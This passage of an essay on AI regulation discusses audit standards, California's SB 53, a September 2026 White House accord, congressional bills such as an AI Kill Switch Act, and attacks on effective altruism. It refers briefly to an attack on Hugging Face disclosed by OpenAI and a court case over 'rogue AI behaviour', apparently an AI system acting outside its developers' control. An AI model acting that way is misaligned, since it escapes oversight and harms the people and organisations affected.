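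Gallagher doesn't think outside audits are enough, because companies would still write the standards. She prefers something like American accounting, where a nonprofit with technical expertise writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system in which governments decide what outcomes they want, and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, by contrast, sees SB 53's lack of detailed rules as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details but objects to leaving them to the companies.

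Critics who argue that commitments replaced a stronger law would have to show that such a law could have been enacted. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that enacting one was difficult even in California, though companies' voluntary promises may have made the veto easier to defend. The frameworks probably made legislation easier to pass but less demanding. That is a worthwhile trade if lawmakers add stricter requirements later, but a poor one if they decide the first law is enough.

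### The accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord of September 2026 mentions codifying its four steps, but it isn't legally binding, so it doesn't oblige its signatories to support a bill or Congress to pass one.

Congress had proposals to consider before the accord. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, according to The Stanford Review. In mid-November, seven weeks after the accord, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that legislators were still debating regulation, including a proposal to make developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits.

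So the accord did not end the debate. It may have helped the audit proposal, because companies that have already hired auditors would lose less from a law requiring audits. But an undecided member of Congress could conclude from the accord that the companies have dealt with the problem.

The accord probably hasn't displaced a law Trump would otherwise have signed, since he already opposed strict regulation. The signatories' lobbying will be better evidence of its effect. The accord will have helped prepare a law if they argue for compulsory audits once they are paying for their own, but it will have served as a substitute, as critics claim, if they cite it as a reason to delay legislation.

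### The backlash against effective altruism

Opponents of regulation have found it easy to attack advocates for their ties to effective altruism. In September 2026 the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets these attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation.

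In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70% leaned left, 75% were white and nearly 69% were male, which makes the movement easy to caricature. People who want stricter AI rules for different reasons may now avoid its organisations, or have to explain that they don't belong to them. Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could damage the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules.

The Stanford Review went further, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It cited shared funders and friendships, as well as how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he used an account less than a week old to post about leaving. Calvin was one of three people who reposted him within 15 minutes.

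This remains an allegation. The interview suggests that Coxon planned his publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but it doesn't show that he coordinated with Amodei, the members of Congress or the organisers of the employees' statement. The Stanford Review includes no replies from the people it names, though Amodei had already denied being part of the movement. The Review also concedes that the recommendations it attributes to the network could reduce existential risk.

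The attacks don't seem to have made the public less worried about AI. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though one poll can't show what effect the attacks had. Later that month, Trump still signed the accord, which included a version of the outside checks that effective altruists had been asking for.
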